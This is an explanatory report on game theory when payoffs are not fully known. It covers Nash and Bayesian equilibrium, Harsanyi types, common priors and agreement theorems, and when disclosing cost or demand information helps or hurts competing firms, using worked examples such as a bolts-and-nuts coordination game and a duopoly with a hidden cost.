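# Learning and equilibrium in games when payoffs are not fully known

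## What does it mean for players to know the payoffs?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what several parties do. Its models consist of players, the actions open to each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is by a player's own preferences. Economists use such models to study price competition, auctions and bargaining, and biologists use them to study animal behaviour.

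Most of the standard models also assume complete information, meaning that every player knows every payoff, knows that the others know them, and so on. In practice this seldom holds. A firm rarely knows its rival's costs, and a bidder rarely knows what a painting is worth to the other bidders. Since the 1960s theorists have studied what sensible players do when they have only probabilistic beliefs about the payoffs. A largely separate literature asks whether players who start without knowing the payoffs can reach an equilibrium by playing the same game many times and adjusting as they go.

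### Bolts and nuts

Suppose Rowena makes bolts and Colin makes nuts. Each chooses a coarse or fine thread before seeing the other's choice, and a bolt is worth nothing without a nut that fits it. Coarse thread is cheaper to cut, so both do better if they both choose coarse than if they both choose fine. Rowena's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Colin: coarse | Colin: fine |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena: coarse** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
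| **Rowena: fine** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers and the two names come from an example in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995). That example has no story, so this report adds the bolts and nuts to make it concrete.

A best response is an action that earns a player the most given what the others choose. Here the best response is always to match. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. This game has three: both players cut coarse, both cut fine, or each chooses at random, cutting coarse with probability 1/3. In the third, coarse earns 2 × 1/3 on average and fine earns 1 × 2/3. These are equal, so neither player gains by changing strategy.

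If Rowena and Colin choose again every month, the table is the stage game of a repeated game, and each of them can use what happened in earlier months. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) says that the simplest setting for a theory of learning is one where players face a series of anonymous opponents, because then nobody can gain by trying to influence what a particular opponent does later. If Rowena instead faces the same Colin every month, she might cut coarse at a loss for a while in the hope of getting him to change his choice.

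### What a player may not know

Rowena may not know her own payoffs, perhaps because she doesn't know what price coarse bolts will fetch. Streb (2015), in *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium*, identifies an early example in the work of the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, who wrote in 1838 about a monopolist unable to observe the demand curve. That seller can still find the best price by trial and error. Aumann and Brandenburger point out that a modeller can remove this kind of ignorance by defining "payoff" as the payoff a player expects, since people know their own expectations. That definition seems harmless for a single decision, but it is less helpful for a learner, whose expectation changes with every month's takings.

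She may instead not know Colin's payoffs. Suppose Colin may have a foreign buyer for fine nuts, who would give him a payoff of 3 whatever thread Rowena cuts. If the buyer exists, Colin will cut fine, and Rowena should too. If there is no buyer, coarse may well be the better choice. Rowena's own payoffs are the same in both cases, but her best choice depends on Colin's.

In some games, a player can decide what to do without knowing the other players' payoffs. Streb works through a small version of Cournot's duopoly in which two owners of mineral springs, with no costs, each sell either 2 units or 2.67, at a price of 8 minus the total. Each earns 8 if both sell 2, and 7.1 if both sell 2.67. If they differ, the larger seller earns 8.9 and the smaller one 6.7. Each owner therefore earns more by selling 2.67 whatever the other does, and can choose that amount without knowing anything about the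 other's preferences.

Finally, a player may know all the payoffs but not what the others believe about them. Suppose the foreign buyer has gone and Rowena has heard. Both players now know every number in the table, but Colin thinks Rowena hasn't heard. He expects her to cut fine, so he cuts fine. If she can follow his reasoning, she cuts fine as well, and they earn 1 each although both know that 2 was available.

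Common knowledge is missing here. A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, and common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class in which each student has privately learned that the instructor will be late. Each may think that nobody else knows. Once one student says it aloud, the fact becomes common knowledge.

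The extra layers can change what people do, as an old puzzle in the same entry shows. Two diners at a barbecue have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and that a bell will ring repeatedly until the messy have wiped their faces. At the first ring neither moves. Each then reasons that if their own face were clean, the other would have seen no messy face and wiped immediately, so both wipe at the second ring. Both already knew that somebody was messy, but neither could have drawn this inference without the announcement.

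Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considers two competing firms, neither of which knows the other's costs or how much the other knows about its own. The first firm's choice depends on what it expects the second firm's payoffs to be, on what it thinks the second firm expects the first firm's payoffs to be, on what it thinks the second firm believes about those first expectations, and so on indefinitely. Harsanyi blamed this regress for the slow progress of research on games with incomplete information. He avoided it by giving each player a "type", which summarizes everything the player privately knows, and assuming that all players share the same probability distribution over types.

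Harsanyi also warned against confusing *incomplete* information with *imperfect* information. Information is incomplete if some player is unsure which game is being played, for instance because they don't know somebody's payoffs. It is imperfect if some player hasn't seen all the moves made so far, including chance moves such as the deal of the cards. Poker has complete but imperfect information if the players care only about the money and all know this about each other. They know what each hand wins but can't see each other's hands. The bolts and nuts game also has imperfect information, since each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. Doubts about other parts of a game, such as which actions a rival has available, also make information incomplete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), Harsanyi held that a modeller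 can always restate these as doubts about payoffs.

### What a learner sees

In a repeated game, a player who doesn't know the payoffs at the start may learn about them during play. How much the player learns depends on what they see at the end of each round.

| What the player sees after each round | What the player can work out from it | A market example |
|---|---|---|
| All actions and all payoffs | The payoff table, one cell at a time, for the combinations that come up | Two companies with one product each, which publish their prices and profits |
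| All actions and its own payoff | How the others tend to play, and its own half of the table | Two petrol stations on one road, with prices on the signs and costs kept private |
| Its own payoff only | Which of its own actions has paid best so far | An advertiser who bids for space online and sees its own sales but no rival's bid |
| Nothing | Only what it could have reasoned out beforehand | Landowners who plant timber every year, out of one another's sight, and will sell none for decades |

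The case in the first row is rarer than the example suggests. Published accounts show how much money a firm makes, but they don't show whether the manager across the road cares about profit, market share, or not being fired.

Much of the theory that Fudenberg and Levine survey belongs to the second row and also assumes that players know their own payoff function before they start. A player who knows it can use what Colin did this month to calculate what the other thread would have earned, whereas a player in the third row knows what coarse earned and can only guess about fine. In games with several moves, even a player who sees every action can't tell from those actions what an opponent would have done had play gone differently.

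### Why assume that everyone knows the payoffs?

Knowing the payoffs lets players and theorists work out what will happen without waiting to see it. John Nash gave two interpretations of equilibrium in his 1950 doctoral thesis, and Streb's account of them is mostly about what each requires players to know. In the first, players deduce what everybody will do. A correct deduction has to be an equilibrium, since otherwise somebody who believed it would act against it. Nash saw that this requires players to know "the full structure of the game". In the second, which he called the mass-action interpretation, players don't need to know the structure or be good at reasoning. They learn from experience which strategies do well, and if their behavior settles down, it does so at an equilibrium.

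The first reading makes a strong assumption, because payoffs are preferences, which nobody can see. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) point out in a footnote to *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that what other players do is much easier to observe than why they do it. Anyone can measure the nuts Colin cuts, but his reason for cutting them that way might be the foreign buyer, an old machine, or a mistaken idea about Rowena. Harsanyi thought it a major deficiency of the game theory of the time that it was almost entirely restricted to complete information.

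Complete information also doesn't guarantee equilibrium by itself. Suppose the payoff table and both players' rationality are common knowledge. Rationality here means that each player maximizes expected payoff given their beliefs. Rowena may still cut fine because she expects Colin to, while Colin cuts coarse because he expects Rowena to. Both have acted sensibly on their expectations, and both earn 0. As Fudenberg and Levine explain, common knowledge of rationality doesn't make players' expectations agree.

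### How little equilibrium requires

Equilibrium doesn't need complete information either. Aumann and Brandenburger first observe that the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium if each player is rational, knows his or her own payoffs, and knows the strategies that the others have chosen. A rational player who knows the others' choices picks a best response to them, and choices that are all best responses to one another are by definition a Nash equilibrium. Rowena doesn't have to know Colin's payoffs or even think that he is rational.

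Their example with the coarse and fine numbers shows how thin the knowledge can be. (They count a player as knowing something if the player gives it probability 1.) Both players choose what is here the fine thread, and each knows that the other does. Rowena, though, doesn't know that Colin knows. She thinks it equally likely that he is split half and half over what she will do and is cutting fine regardless. That would be a blunder, since with such beliefs coarse would earn him 1 on average and fine only 1/2. So Rowena gives an even chance to Colin's being irrational, and the two of them are in equilibrium all the same. (It is the worse of the two matching equilibria. The observation has nothing to offer on which one players end up in.)

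This contradicted a common view. Aumann and Brandenburger list about a dozen works that tie Nash equilibrium to common knowledge, including their own. Aumann had written in 1987 that the common knowledge assumption "underlies all of game theory and much of economic theory", a claim he and Brandenburger retract in their 1995 paper.

The first result requires players to know what the others have chosen, which they can't observe in a simultaneous game. Aumann and Brandenburger therefore prove a second result for players who have only *conjectures*, or probabilities over what the other will do. In a two-player game, if each player knows both payoff functions, the other's conjecture, and that the other is rational, then the pair of conjectures is a Nash equilibrium, with each conjecture read as a mixed strategy of the player it is about. If Colin's conjecture gives positive probability to one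 of Rowena's actions, that action must be a best response to her conjecture about him, because he knows her payoffs, her conjecture, and that she is rational. The same argument applies with the roles reversed, so the two conjectures satisfy the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

Here knowing one's own payoffs is no longer enough. Suppose there are no foreign buyers, but Rowena is certain that Colin has one for fine nuts, and Colin is certain that Rowena has one for coarse bolts. She therefore expects fine nuts from him, and he expects coarse bolts from her. Each can know what the other expects and still think the other rational, because the imagined buyer would justify the other's expected choice. But coarse bolts and fine nuts are not an equilibrium of the actual game. Rowena, expecting fine nuts, cuts fine bolts, while Colin, expecting coarse bolts, cuts coarse nuts, so the parts don't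 fit.

With three or more players, the requirements are stronger still. The players must know one another's payoffs and rationality as before, though the payoffs need not be common knowledge. Their conjectures must be common knowledge, and they must share a common prior, so that any difference in their beliefs comes from a difference in information. These conditions are needed partly because two players may disagree about a third, and partly because a player may believe that two opponents' choices are correlated. In one of the paper's examples, everyone agrees on the odds for each player's choice, but Rowena's action is sensible only because she thinks the other two players' choices tend to match. If their choices were independent, with the same odds, she would do better to switch.

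One can reasonably ask whether anyone ever knows another person's conjecture. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who has seen the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so knows what he expects of her. They say they don't want to make too much of the example.

So the conditions are sufficient for players to be in equilibrium, but leave open how they came to know each other's strategies. If players can't deduce these from payoffs, the obvious source is past play, which goes out of date. Suppose that last month Rowena cut coarse and Colin cut fine. Each knows their own payoffs, has seen what the other did, and now plays a best response to it, so Rowena switches to fine and Colin to coarse. They fail to match again, swap back the month after, and earn nothing for as long as they keep responding this way.

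That is a crude way to learn, and people in laboratories do better. Fudenberg and Levine report that play is often much closer to equilibrium after several rounds than in the first. But more sophisticated rules don't remove the difficulty altogether. Hart and Mas-Colell studied uncoupled rules, which may use a player's own payoffs and everybody's current strategies but not the other players' payoffs. This is the same information as in Aumann and Brandenburger's preliminary observation. Hart and Mas-Colell show that no such rule leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, within the broad class of smooth adjustment processes they consider. So the information that is enough to keep players at an equilibrium may not be enough for them to reach one from elsewhere.

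## How does equilibrium change when payoffs are private?

A player who can't see another's payoffs can assign probabilities to them, but Harsanyi described how this leads to a regress of beliefs about beliefs. With n players, each one needs n − 1 beliefs about the others' payoffs, (n − 1)² beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. Harsanyi thought any model built this way would be "extremely complicated and cumbersome", even if mathematicians could define all the distributions properly.

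### Replacing the regress with a lottery

In Harsanyi's alternative, each player's type is drawn at random before anyone acts. A player's type fixes their payoffs and private information. Players see only their own type, but they all know the probabilities of the draw, which are called the common prior.

Suppose Rowena may or may not have heard a rumour that Colin has a foreign buyer for fine nuts, and the odds are these:

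| | Rowena has heard the rumour | Rowena has heard nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Colin has a buyer** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Colin has no buyer** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If Rowena has heard the rumour, she puts the chance that Colin has a buyer at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8. If she has heard nothing, she puts it at 0.2. Colin can work this out too. If he has a buyer, he thinks there is a 0.8 chance that she has heard the rumour and puts the chance of a buyer at 0.8, and a 0.2 chance that she has heard nothing and puts it at 0.2. Rowena can then work out what each type of Colin thinks about her, and so on indefinitely. The probabilities of the four combinations of buyer or no buyer and rumour heard or not heard determine the beliefs at every level.

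The lottery turns incomplete information into imperfect information, as in poker, so theorists can analyze the new game with the methods they already had.

Nobody has to believe that the lottery took place. Harsanyi suggested thinking of the players as drawn from populations of possible players, such as firms with different costs, by a social process that an outside observer could describe only in probabilities. The German economist Reinhard Selten proposed another version to him, in which each type is a separate player who chooses an action in case chance selects that type to play. This version makes it easier to see why the analysis must include a plan even for types that don't exist. Colin knows whether he has a buyer, but Rowena doesn't, so her choice depends on what he would do in both cases, and his choice depends on hers.

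### Bayesian equilibrium

In a game with private payoffs, a player's strategy gives an action for every type the player might be. A Bayesian equilibrium is a strategy for each player such that every type does as well as it can, given the other players' strategies and its beliefs about their types.

For two players, write t₁ and t₂ for their types, s₁(t₁) and s₂(t₂) for the actions their strategies prescribe, u₁ for player 1's payoff, and p(t₂ | t₁) for the probability that type t₁ gives to facing type t₂. The strategies are a Bayesian equilibrium if, for every type t₁ and every other action a that player 1 could take,

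Σ p(t₂ | t₁) · u₁(s₁(t₁), s₂(t₂), t₁, t₂) ≥ Σ p(t₂ | t₁) · u₁(a, s₂(t₂), t₁, t₂),

where both sums run over all of player 2's types, and if the same holds with the players' roles reversed. Types may also randomize, in which case the payoffs are averages over their actions.

Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II*, showed that Bayesian equilibria are the Nash equilibria of a game in which a lottery first draws the players' types. A player who chooses an action for each type before the draw wants the highest average payoff across types. Changing what one type does has no effect on what the player's other types earn, so the best plan must be best for each type the lottery might draw. If the numbers of types and actions are finite, Nash's existence theorem guarantees at least one Bayesian equilibrium.

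### Two firms and a hidden cost

Two firms choose how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Firm 1's cost is 3 per unit. Firm 2's cost is 1 or 5 per unit with equal probability, and only firm 2 knows which. Both firms know everything else, including these probabilities.

Firms 1 and 2 produce outputs q₁ and q₂, and firm 2's unit cost is c. Firm 2's profit is (12 − c − q₁ − q₂) × q₂. This is zero when q₂ is 0 or 12 − c − q₁, and it peaks halfway between. Firm 2's best output is therefore (11 − q₁)/2 if its cost is 1 and (7 − q₁)/2 if its cost is 5. Their average is (9 − q₁)/2.

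Firm 1 must choose one output whether firm 2's cost is low or high. Its expected profit is (9 − q₁ − average q₂) × q₁, which is highest at q₁ = (9 − average q₂)/2. Substituting firm 2's average output gives q₁ = (9 + q₁)/4, so firm 1 produces 3. Firm 2 then produces 4 if its cost is low and 2 if it is high.

| Firm 2's cost | Who knows it | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firm 2 only | 3 | 4 |
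| 1 | Both firms | 7/3 | 13/3 |
| 5 | Firm 2 only | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | Both firms | 11/3 | 5/3 |

If firm 1 knew that firm 2 had low costs, it would expect firm 2 to produce a lot and would cut its own output to 7/3. Since it doesn't know, it makes 3, which leaves less of the market for a low-cost firm 2, so firm 2 makes 4 instead of 13/3. A high-cost firm 2 benefits from firm 1's uncertainty. Firm 1 would make 11/3 if it knew that firm 2 had high costs, but it makes only 3 because firm 2 might have low costs, so firm 2 can sell 2 instead of 5/3.

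Firm 2 knows both costs in every row of the table. Its output changes only because of what firm 1 knows. (Firm 1's output of 3 is exactly the average of 7/3 and 11/3 because demand is a straight line. With a curved demand, it generally wouldn't be.)

### How private payoffs can replace randomizing

Private payoffs also help explain mixed strategies. In the mixed equilibrium of the bolts and nuts game, Rowena earns the same on average from either thread, so she has no reason of her own to cut coarse exactly a third of the time. The exact share matters only because a different share would give Colin a reason to change his.

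Harsanyi found a way around this in 1973 with the purification theorem. Suppose that each month each player's coarse cutter is a little sharper or blunter than usual, which changes the payoff from cutting coarse by between −0.1 and 0.1. All values in this range are equally likely, and each player knows only their own. If Colin cuts coarse with probability x, Rowena earns 2x plus her adjustment from coarse and 1 − x from fine, so she should cut coarse whenever her adjustment is above 1 − 3x. Colin faces the same problem. In one equilibrium, both cut coarse when their adjustment is above about 0.036, which happens about 32% of the time.

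Each player now has a definite reason for each month's choice instead of choosing at random, but the other player can't see that reason and knows only the probability of each choice. If the adjustments shrink to between −0.01 and 0.01, the probability of choosing coarse rises to 33.2%, and it approaches 1/3 as the adjustments approach zero. Harsanyi proved that in almost all finite games, every mixed equilibrium is the limit of equilibria like these, as long as the players' small private adjustments are independent of one another.

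The theorem fits Aumann and Brandenburger's reading of a player's mixed strategy as another player's conjecture about what that player will do. It doesn't explain why Rowena and Colin would be at the mixed equilibrium when each would do better if they both always cut coarse.

### Who knows the odds?

Firm 1 doesn't need to know firm 2's cost, but the solution requires the even odds to be common knowledge, meaning that both firms know them, know that the other knows them, and so on. Suppose instead that firm 1 thinks there is a 3/4 chance of a low cost. If this is common knowledge, firm 1 produces 8/3, and firm 2 produces 25/6 if its cost is low or 13/6 if it is high. If firm 2 wrongly believes that even odds are common knowledge, it still produces 4 or 2, and firm 1, if it realizes this, produces 2.75. A modeller can allow for firm 2's mistake by giving firm 1 several types with different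 estimates, but this requires a larger lottery whose odds both firms must know.

The economist Robert Wilson objected to this kind of assumption in 1987. He argued that traders may well all know the rules of an auction but are unlikely to know one another's probability estimates. He thought game theory would become useful for practical problems only if theorists repeatedly weakened its assumptions about what is common knowledge.

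### Can people with the same prior disagree?

A common prior also restricts what people can believe about the world. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people share a prior, it can't be common knowledge between them that they give an event different probabilities. Suppose it were common knowledge that Ann puts the chance of rain at 0.7 and Bob puts it at 0.4. Take all the states consistent with their common knowledge. Ann's probability is 0.7 whatever private information she has within this set, so the prior probability of rain given this set is an average of 0.7s, which is 0.7. The same argument for Bob gives 0.4, which is impossible if they share a prior.

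Ann and Bob can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree, if those probabilities are not common knowledge. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, a, b, c and d. The event is "a or d", and the true state is a. Ann can tell only that the state is a or b, so she gives the event probability 1/2. (In c or d, she could tell only that it was one of those two.) Bob can tell only that the state isn't d, so he gives the event probability 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability. But Bob thinks the state may be c, in which case Ann wouldn't know whether he had ruled out d, and so gave the event probability 1/3, or knew the state was d, and so gave it probability 1. Bob's probability is therefore not common knowledge.

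The same reasoning rules out purely speculative trade. *Data as Commodity* (2025), a paper on the pricing of information, explains that if it is common knowledge that both sides accept a bet, somebody must expect to lose and would decline. Yet people do seem to trade shares because they disagree about what the shares are worth. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) takes open disagreement among apparently rational people as evidence against the common prior. He also asks why economists let people have their own utilities but not their own probabilities, when the standard theory of rational choice derives both separately for each person.

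One defence of the common prior assumption is that models could explain anything if each person could have any prior. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, finds this unconvincing, because economists already let preferences vary from person to person, which is no less ad hoc than letting priors vary.

*Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) tests whether shared experience brings people's beliefs together. In its model, two people with different priors see the same endless series of signals. If they are also unsure how to interpret the signals, they may never agree. For example, two investors can read the same company reports for years and still disagree if one trusts the accountants less.

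### Does a prior need a past?

Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, questioned whether the common prior assumption has a clear meaning. He was responding to Aumann's claim that rational players who share a prior over everything, including their own choices, must play a correlated equilibrium. This is a joint distribution of actions such that each player, told only their own action, has no reason to deviate.

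Gul considers two interpretations of the prior. In the first, there was once a stage at which no player had private information, and the prior is a belief the players actually held then, but Bayesian decision theory doesn't require them all to have held the same one. In the second, there was never such a stage. Firm 2, for instance, may always have known its own cost. Only the players' present beliefs then exist, and the prior is just a convenient way of writing them down.

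Aumann replied that the earlier stage can be hypothetical, since axioms often concern "hypothetical, artificial situations that never existed". He showed that a common prior exists if players with the same information always assign the same probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule. Hédoin thinks this comes close to assuming the conclusion. That seems right, because someone who doubts that equally informed people must agree will reject Aumann's premise for the same reason.

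Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, take the more promising approach of restating the assumption as a condition on players' current beliefs. In finite models, a common prior exists exactly when there is no bet that all players would accept with common knowledge that each expects to gain. This gives the assumption a meaning without requiring an earlier stage, but it makes the apparent evidence from financial markets harder to dismiss.

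The table of rumours shows how strict the condition is. Rowena puts the chance of a buyer at 0.8 if she has heard the rumour and 0.2 if she hasn't. When there is a buyer, Colin puts the chance that she has heard it at 0.8. Given these three beliefs, a common prior requires him to put that chance at 0.2 when there is no buyer. If he puts it at 0.3, no lottery can produce all four beliefs. Nyarko (2010) proved in general that the combinations of beliefs consistent with a common prior have measure zero among all possible combinations, so beliefs picked at random would almost never fit. People don't pick their beliefs at random, but anyone who assumes a common prior needs a reason to expect those beliefs to fit.

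A good reason for people to share a prior might not make that prior common knowledge. Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, points out that the usual argument for a shared prior is that rational people with the same evidence should have the same beliefs. This may give them the same prior, but it doesn't ensure they know that the others have it too. Lederman constructs cases where people share a prior and have common knowledge of each other's probabilities, but still disagree because the prior itself isn't common knowledge.

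### What remains without a common prior

Types don't require a common prior. The definition of Bayesian equilibrium uses only each type's beliefs about the others, and a modeller can specify these directly. Harsanyi credits Selten with observing that the version of the game with one player per type works even when no single lottery fits everyone's beliefs. *Data as Commodity* drops the common prior because its players don't realize that others may be better informed.

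Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that, under fairly mild technical conditions, types can represent all possible beliefs. They started with every infinite list of beliefs whose levels are consistent with one another. If Rowena gives the buyer probability 0.8, for example, her joint beliefs about the buyer and Colin's opinions must also give the buyer 0.8. Mertens and Zamir proved that each such list corresponds to a single probability distribution over the payoffs and the other players' lists. A list can therefore serve as a type, and the set of all the lists is a "universal type space", which contains the beliefs of every smaller model.

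The universal type space resolves the worry about types but not the one about priors, because it includes many beliefs that no common prior could produce. It is also far too large for most practical work. The two-firm example uses a tiny part of it and makes the substantive assumption that both firms know they are in that part.

Some recent work assumes neither a common prior nor equilibrium. *Strategic Type Spaces* (2026) uses interim correlated rationalizability, which repeatedly discards every action that isn't a best response to any belief about the other players' remaining actions. In the two-firm example, firm 1 would never make more than 4.5, its best output if firm 2 made nothing. A low-cost firm 2 will therefore make at least 3.25 and a high-cost one at least 1.25. Further rounds limit firm 1 to between 2.25 and 3.375, and eventually close in on 3 for firm 1, 4 for a low-cost firm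 2 and 2 for a high-cost one. The firms still have to know that firm 2 is equally likely to have low or high costs, but they don't have to know each other's strategies. In the original bolts and nuts game, the same method discards nothing, since either thread is a best response if the other player is likely enough to choose it.

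## Who gains when payoff information is disclosed before play?

In the two-firm example, both firms' profits depend on what firm 1 knows about firm 2's cost. Firms can change what a rival knows by publishing accounts, hiring an auditor or simply talking. Information helps a person deciding alone, who can always ignore it, but it does not always help a player in a game.

### How knowing more can hurt

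Suppose Colin can make standard nuts, which earn him 2, or special nuts in brass or steel. Customers will want only one of the two metals. Special nuts earn him 3 if he picks that metal and nothing if he picks the other. If he thinks the metals equally likely, a special nut earns 1.5 on average, so he makes standard nuts. If somebody tells him which metal customers want, he earns 3. If the news were useless, he could ignore it and still earn 2. The statistician Leonard Savage made this argument in general form, writing that "the person is free to ignore the observation."

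Now suppose Colin earns this much only if Rowena pays to enlarge his workshop, and a tenth as much otherwise. She gains from paying only if he makes standard nuts, which fit her bolts, and she must decide before she sees what he makes.

| | Colin: standard | Colin: special, right metal | Colin: special, wrong metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rowena: pays** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Rowena: doesn't pay** | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |

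If neither knows which metal customers want, standard nuts are Colin's best choice whatever Rowena does. She therefore pays, and both earn 2. If Colin knows the metal, and Rowena knows that he knows, she expects special nuts and keeps her money. Colin's payoff falls from 2 to 0.3, and hers from 2 to 1. He would like to promise to ignore what he knows, but she has no reason to believe him, because once she has paid he earns 3 by using it. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, takes these payoffs from a textbook by Martin Osborne, whose example has no nuts in it. (Wheeler also argues that free information can hurt even a lone decision maker, if that person's beliefs are ranges instead of exact probabilities.)

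Colin is worse off because Rowena knows he is informed. If he had found out in secret, she would have paid and he would have earned 3. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects that examples like this compare equilibria of two different games. Neyman proves that if one player learns more while the others' information stays the same, and both situations belong to one larger game, the better-informed player can't be worse off in equilibrium. The objection is fair, but it covers only learning that stays secret, and rivals often notice when a firm does something like hire an auditor.

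Information disclosed to every player can also hurt every player. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse*, repeat an example in which two people guess the colour of a card, and the second hears the first one's guess. If they agree, each gets $2, right or wrong. If they differ, whoever is right gets $6. When neither has seen the card, the second player names the other colour, and each gets $3 on average. When both have seen it, both name its true colour, and each gets $2.

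In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, extra information can't hurt the player who gets it. A player's equilibrium payoff is the most that player can guarantee against any opponent, and an informed player can guarantee at least as much as before by ignoring the information. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, find that information also can't hurt in games where one outcome is best for all the informed players. In other games, the better-informed player may even earn less than the other. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, find this in some games with a single equilibrium, because a player who knows more about economic conditions may be less sure what the rival will do.

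### What the two firms earn

In the two-firm example, the price is 12 minus total output, firm 1's unit cost is 3, and firm 2's is 1 or 5 with equal probability. The outputs already found for each case give these profits:

| Firm 2's cost | Who knows it | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firm 2 only | 6 | 16 |
| 1 | Both firms | 5.4 | 18.8 |
| 5 | Firm 2 only | 12 | 4 |
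| 5 | Both firms | 13.4 | 2.8 |

Firm 2 therefore wants firm 1 to know its cost if the cost is low, and wants to hide it if the cost is high. But before firm 2 learns its own cost, it would agree to a rule that always made the cost public, because the rule would raise its average profit from 10 to about 10.8. Profit rises because firm 1 would produce less when firm 2's cost is low, which is when firm 2 sells the most, and would produce more only when firm 2's cost is high and it sells the least.

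Disclosure raises firm 1's average profit from 9 to about 9.4. But firm 1 does worse when it learns that firm 2 has low costs, because firm 2 can then count on firm 1 to cut its output.

Disclosing the cost hurts buyers slightly. Their surplus, meaning what they would have been willing to pay minus what they did pay, averages 18.5 when the cost is hidden and about 18.2 when it is known. Total output averages 6 either way, but it varies between 5 and 7 when the cost is hidden and only between about 5.3 and 6.7 when it is known. Buyers benefit from the wider variation because they gain more when output is above average than they lose when it is below.

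### When silence gives a firm away

If firm 2 can prove its cost for free, the low-cost type does so and earns 18.8 instead of 16. Firm 1 then infers from silence that firm 2 has high costs, so the high-cost type earns 2.8 instead of 4 even though it discloses nothing.

Economists call this unravelling, and it also happens with many possible costs. In this market, firm 1's best output is 2 plus a third of the cost it expects firm 2 to have, so firm 2 always wants its cost to seem lower than it is. Suppose that cost is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. If firm 2 stayed silent whatever its cost, firm 1 would expect a cost of 3, so firm 2 would gain by disclosing a cost of 1 or 2. The average of the remaining costs is 4, so it would disclose a cost of 3 too. That leaves an average of 4.5, so it would also disclose a cost of 4. Firm 2 has nothing to gain from disclosing only when its cost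 is 5, and firm 1 can then infer that cost from its silence.

Currarini and Feri note in *Information sharing in oligopoly* that unravelling may fail when rivals are unsure whether a firm has any information to disclose. It may also fail when rivals doubt that the firm can prove what it knows. Suppose firm 2 has one of the two original costs and only an even chance of being able to prove it. A silent firm 2 is then low-cost with probability 1/3, and firm 1 produces about 3.2 units. A high-cost firm 2 earns about 3.6, because firm 1 may mistake it for a low-cost firm that cannot prove its cost.

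Charging for proof can also stop disclosure. If an audit is always available and costs 2, a low-cost firm 2 will buy one. If it costs 6, no firm will. At a price of 4 there are two equilibria. If firm 1 treats silence as uninformative, an audit raises a low-cost firm's profit by only 2.8 before the fee, so the firm stays silent. If firm 1 takes silence as a sign of high costs, an audit raises that profit from 13.4 to 18.8 before the fee, so the firm buys one. Firm 1's belief is correct in both cases, provided firm 2 knows which belief firm 1 holds.

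If firm 2 can talk but can't prove anything, its claims have no effect. Suppose firm 1 believed any claim of low costs. A high-cost firm 2 could then claim low costs, firm 1 would cut its output to 7/3, and firm 2 would earn 5.4 instead of 4. Both types would make the claim, so firm 1 learns nothing from it, and firm 2's profits stay at 16 with low costs and 4 with high costs.

The ability to prove things can hurt the player who has it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses situations in which the receiver would use full information against the sender, as an employer might by offering a worker the lowest wage that the worker would accept. In some equilibria, the sender does worse than if no evidence existed, while in others she does about as well as if she could have committed in advance to a rule for what to reveal.

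### Should competitors share what they know?

Much of the research on firms examines whether they would agree to share information before they receive it. Rivals can't infer anything about a firm's information from a decision made at that stage, so unravelling can't start, and the firm compares its average profits with and without sharing. Its choice depends on whether firms set quantities or prices, and on whether they are unsure about costs or demand.

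The quantity example with uncertain costs is one of the four cases. For uncertain demand, suppose neither firm has any costs and the price is either 9 or 15 minus total output, with equal probability. For price competition, suppose each firm's sales are 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, with the original costs. If demand is the uncertain part, costs are again zero and the 12 becomes 9 or 15. In each case only firm 2 has the information, and its average profits are these:

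| Firms choose | Firm 2 knows | Average profit if it conceals | Average profit if it discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Its own cost | 10 | 10.8 |
| Quantities | Demand | 18.3 | 17 |
| Prices | Its own cost | 20 | 19.7 |
| Prices | Demand | 33.1 | 34 |

When firms sell substitutes and choose quantities, a firm that tells its rival demand is strong hurts itself, because the rival produces more just when there is most to sell. If they choose prices instead, sharing the same news helps the firm because the rival charges more. Xavier Vives proved this in *Duopoly information equilibrium* (1984) for two firms that each have some private information about demand. The pattern reverses if the goods are complements, like nuts and bolts.

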